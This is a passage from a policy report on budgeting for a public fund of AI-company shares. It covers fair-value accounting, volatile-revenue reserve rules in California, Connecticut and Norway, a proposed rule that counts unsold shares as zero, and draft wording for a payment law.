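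Some budget analysts reject fair value. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP), a think tank, argues that the standard method already counts all cash going into and out of the Treasury, and that fair value adds a cost beyond those cash flows. CBPP has admitted that this argument conflicted with its own 2005 analysis of investing Social Security money in shares, and it changed its conclusion about shares to match.

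CBPP is right that the government never makes a payment for the risk premium. The argument works best for thousands of loans, where a few defaults hardly change the total. It is weaker for one block of AI shares, because they could all lose value together. Hamilton and colleagues point out that the government can carry a loss forward for a while but must eventually raise taxes or cut spending to cover it.

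Congress has required a risk adjustment for shares before. OMB notes that a separate accounting law replaced the usual cash rules for the 2008 bank rescue programme. CBO later used the same approach for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, with rates that matched investments of similar risk. A law creating an AI fund could include the same requirement.

### Rules that set volatile revenue aside

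Some governments already separate money that depends on markets from money they can expect every year.

In California, taxes on capital gains rise and fall with the stock market. Under Proposition 2, which voters approved in 2014, the state sets aside an amount each year:

**amount set aside = 1.5% of general revenue + capital gains taxes above 8% of general taxes**

Suppose general revenue is $200 billion, all from taxes, including $24 billion from taxes on capital gains. The state sets aside the $8 billion above the $16 billion threshold plus another $3 billion, for a total of $11 billion before subtracting the schools' share. Until 2029–30, half pays down debts and half goes into a reserve.

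California's reserve held about $22 billion when the state began drawing on it in 2024, and the state budgeted to use about $12 billion over two years. This made the cuts smaller but didn't prevent a deficit. The reserve can't grow beyond 10% of general taxes, so most of the very large surplus of 2021–22 didn't go into it, and the state spent or refunded much of that money shortly before capital gains dropped.

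Connecticut's "volatility cap", which began in fiscal 2018, covers the income tax that people pay directly instead of through their employers, most of it on investment and business income:

**amount set aside = direct income tax payments − threshold**

The threshold started at $3.15 billion and grows with the state's personal income. Everything above it goes into a reserve or, once the reserve is full, toward paying down pension debt. The state set aside about $1.5 billion in the first year, partly because hedge-fund managers were bringing overseas fees home before a federal tax deadline. In later years it set aside from roughly $500 million to $3 billion. By 2024 the state had put more than $8 billion extra into its pension funds.

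Critics in Connecticut say the threshold is too low. Revenue passed it in each of the first seven years, so some of the money the state set aside was recurring, and legislators could have spent it on services. Any cautious rule risks setting aside too much, and a government can reduce that risk by reviewing the threshold every few years.

Norway removes oil money from the budget balance altogether:

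**non-oil balance = revenue excluding oil and gas − spending excluding oil and gas**

The non-oil balance is in deficit every year, and the government covers the gap with the transfer from its fund that the 3% guide is meant to limit. A rise in oil or share prices doesn't improve this balance, so a finance minister can't cite one as evidence of a healthier budget. By the same method, the US deficit for fiscal 2025 would have been $1.78 trillion whatever the price of AI shares.

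### A counting procedure

Congress could combine these rules into a procedure for deciding how much of a public stake's income can support yearly spending. This report assembled the version described here, and no government uses it in exactly this form.

1. Count the dividends that the fund has already received, up to its share of the companies' operating profits. Treat anything above that as a superdividend.
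2. Count a fixed percentage of the fund's diversified assets each year. A rate of 4% is used here, which a broad mix of shares can probably sustain.
3. Treat superdividends and the proceeds of selling AI shares as one-off money. The fund can use them to buy diversified assets or pay down debt, but not for yearly spending.
4. Count unsold AI shares as zero.

In a formula:

**recurring funding = ordinary dividends received last year + 4% × diversified assets at the end of last year**

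Suppose prices don't change and the fund receives the $800 billion of shares on 1 October 2027, the first day of fiscal 2028. During that year it collects dividends of 0.5% and sells a tenth of its shares to buy a broad index fund. Congress can then work out what is available for fiscal 2029.

| Item at the end of fiscal 2028 | Value | Counts towards fiscal 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends received | $4 billion | $4 billion |
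| Diversified assets, from selling AI shares | $80 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Unsold AI shares | $720 billion | none |
| Total | | $7.2 billion, or $21 a person |

A 5% payout on the headline value would have been budgeted at $40 billion, or $118 a person. If AI shares halved in the first months of fiscal 2029, that payout would drop to $20 billion. The $7.2 billion would still be available, because the fund would already hold the dividends and the draw would come from assets it had moved out of AI shares.

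The recurring funding grows as the fund diversifies. If the fund sells another $80 billion of AI shares each year, and both groups of shares keep up with inflation after the payouts, the funding reaches about $18 billion after five years, or $54 a person. Once the fund has sold all its AI shares, it reaches $32 billion, or $94 a person, the same as a 4% payout on the whole stake. This procedure delays the full payment until the money behind it is less risky.

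The one-off money could also reduce the national debt. A Senate bill from June, listed on Quiver Quantitative's legislation tracker (*S. 4798*, 2026), would require the government to sell its stakes in private companies and use the proceeds to pay down the debt. At an interest rate of 2.5% after inflation, paying off $80 billion of debt would save about $2 billion a year. That is less than the $3.2 billion draw from an index fund, but the saving wouldn't depend on the stock market.

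### The objection that this ignores public wealth

Counting unsold shares as zero seems to ignore real wealth, since a country with $800 billion of AI shares is richer than the same country without them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Outdated Budget Rules Are Holding Back American Industrial Policy* similarly criticizes the existing federal rules, which record the cost of buying shares but not what they are worth afterwards. When an agency buys shares, the full price counts against its budget, whereas only the expected cost of a loan does. As a result, the article argues, agencies avoid shares even when shares would suit the project better. The US agency that invests in foreign development projects has bought less equity each year since 2022.

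The article proposes letting agencies borrow part of the purchase price from the Treasury. At first an agency would need $85 of its own budget for every $100 of shares, falling to as little as $65 if the programme looked likely to recover at least 90% of its money. The agency would still get no credit for a profit. The article also avoids valuing each year's holdings, because that would create an accounting "nightmare".

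This problem doesn't arise with donated shares, because they don't use up any agency's budget. But Congress might still spend too little on people who need help now. By the earlier estimate, a fund holding only large AI companies could sustain a payout of 2.0–3.4%, or $47–80 a person, so counting unsold shares as zero is stricter than necessary. If Congress trusted the estimate, it could count 2% of their value each year, or $16 billion on the full stake. But to pay that, the fund would have to sell AI shares every year, including after a crash, and the estimate depends on an average return that nobody knows. Any money Congress doesn't spend also stays in the fund and can pay for larger payouts later.

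Uncertain gains should count as zero only in the yearly spending budget. The government should still publish what the shares are worth, as the Treasury does in the annual financial report for its stakes in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Voters could then see the public's wealth, but legislators couldn't spend a rise in the share price. If the budget had counted the Intel stake at its June peak of $61.1 billion, the government would have had to record a loss of $36.7 billion by 6 November.

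A stronger criticism is that the fund can increase its recurring funding only by selling AI shares, which would also mean giving up the votes and the insurance against lost wages that the shares provide. If Congress wanted the shares mainly for the votes and insurance, it would have to accept small payments until the companies paid larger dividends.

### Who bears the losses

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the losses, not the federal government. Sanders said the public would lose no money "even if there is a bust in the bubble", according to The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026).

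Part of this is correct. Shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts when it fails, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue an insolvent AI company.

The fund would lose money along with the other shareholders. A 53% fall, as in Norway's AI crash scenario, would take $3.7 trillion from a $7 trillion fund and cut a 5% payout from about $1,030 a person to $484. Households that had come to rely on the payment would feel the loss even though the government had never bought a share.

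If Congress had promised a fixed $1,030 payment, the budget would absorb the loss, as with the flat $118 payment but on a much larger scale. The Treasury would have to cover the missing $546 a person, or about $186 billion, which would add roughly a tenth to a deficit the size of 2025's. The bill contains no such promise, but the sponsors' claim holds only as long as Congress lets the payments fall.

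Congress might also raise payments in good years and protect them in bad ones. Hamilton and colleagues expect that people would save less if they believed in such protection. Suppose the $800 billion stake in the running example is equally likely to be 30% higher or 30% lower in a given year. A 5% payout would then be either $52 billion or $28 billion, averaging $40 billion. If Congress refuses to pay less than $40 billion, the average payout rises to $46 billion, and the budget has to supply $12 billion in every bad year. Tax revenue would often be falling in those years too.

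### Wording the payment law

Under federal budget rules, the wording of a law determines how much of this risk the Treasury takes on. If a law entitles each resident to $118 a year, the government owes the money even if the fund has lost half its value. If the law instead entitles each resident to an equal share of what the fund can pay, the Treasury owes no more than that. The White House guide calls this second kind of spending authority "indefinite" because the amount depends on later circumstances. Many federal trust funds already operate this way.

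S. 4825, a U.S. Senate bill, sets each fiscal year's payout as a percentage of the fund's average month-end value during that same year, which is the wrong period to use because nobody can know the amount until the last day. If Congress sent out $350 billion early in the year and the fund's value then halved for the last six months, the correct amount would be $262.5 billion, and each person would have received $257 too much.

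Congress would have to approve the money every year, and it has passed all its regular spending bills on time in only three years since 1977: 1989, 1995 and 1997. A permanent appropriation, like Social Security's, would make the payments more reliable but give legislators less control over the money.

A payment law built on the counting procedure could contain these provisions.

| Provision | Possible wording |
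|---|---|
| Payment | Each eligible resident shall receive an equal share of the distributable amount, less any sum the fund keeps for the reserve. |
| Distributable amount | Ordinary dividends that the fund received in the previous fiscal year, plus 4% of the value of its diversified assets on the last day of that year, less running costs. |
| Reserve | The fund shall keep back a tenth of the distributable amount each year until the reserve equals half of one year's amount. |
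| Cut rule | If the distributable amount falls, the reserve shall cover half of the fall for no more than two years. The Treasury shall not cover the rest. |
| Ban on advances | The fund shall not borrow, pledge its shares or accept dividends for future years in advance. |

Suppose the fund has sold all its AI shares and can distribute $32 billion a year. While the reserve is filling, each person receives $85 a year instead of $94. After five years the reserve holds $16 billion, and payments rise to the full $94.

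Then the diversified assets lose a quarter of their value, and the distributable amount falls to $24 billion. The reserve adds $4 billion a year for two years, so each person receives $82 a year. In the third year the payment falls to $71 and rises again only when the fund recovers. Households get two years' warning of the full cut, the Treasury pays nothing, and the reserve still has $8 billion.

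The ban on advances would rule out arrangements like Mongolia's with its Chinese customer and bank loans like those that paid for Bolivia's first Bonosol. The Antideficiency Act already bars federal agencies from spending money before Congress has provided it. But Congress could still let a fund borrow, so the payment law needs its own ban.

A later Congress could change the payment rule however it is worded. The federal government owns the assets of most of its trust funds, and legislators can change what those funds pay, or what they pay for, by passing another law. A future majority could replace the equal share with a fixed sum just before an election as easily as it could cancel the payments. A clear rule would at least make the change visible, because legislators would have to vote openly for the Treasury to take on the risk.
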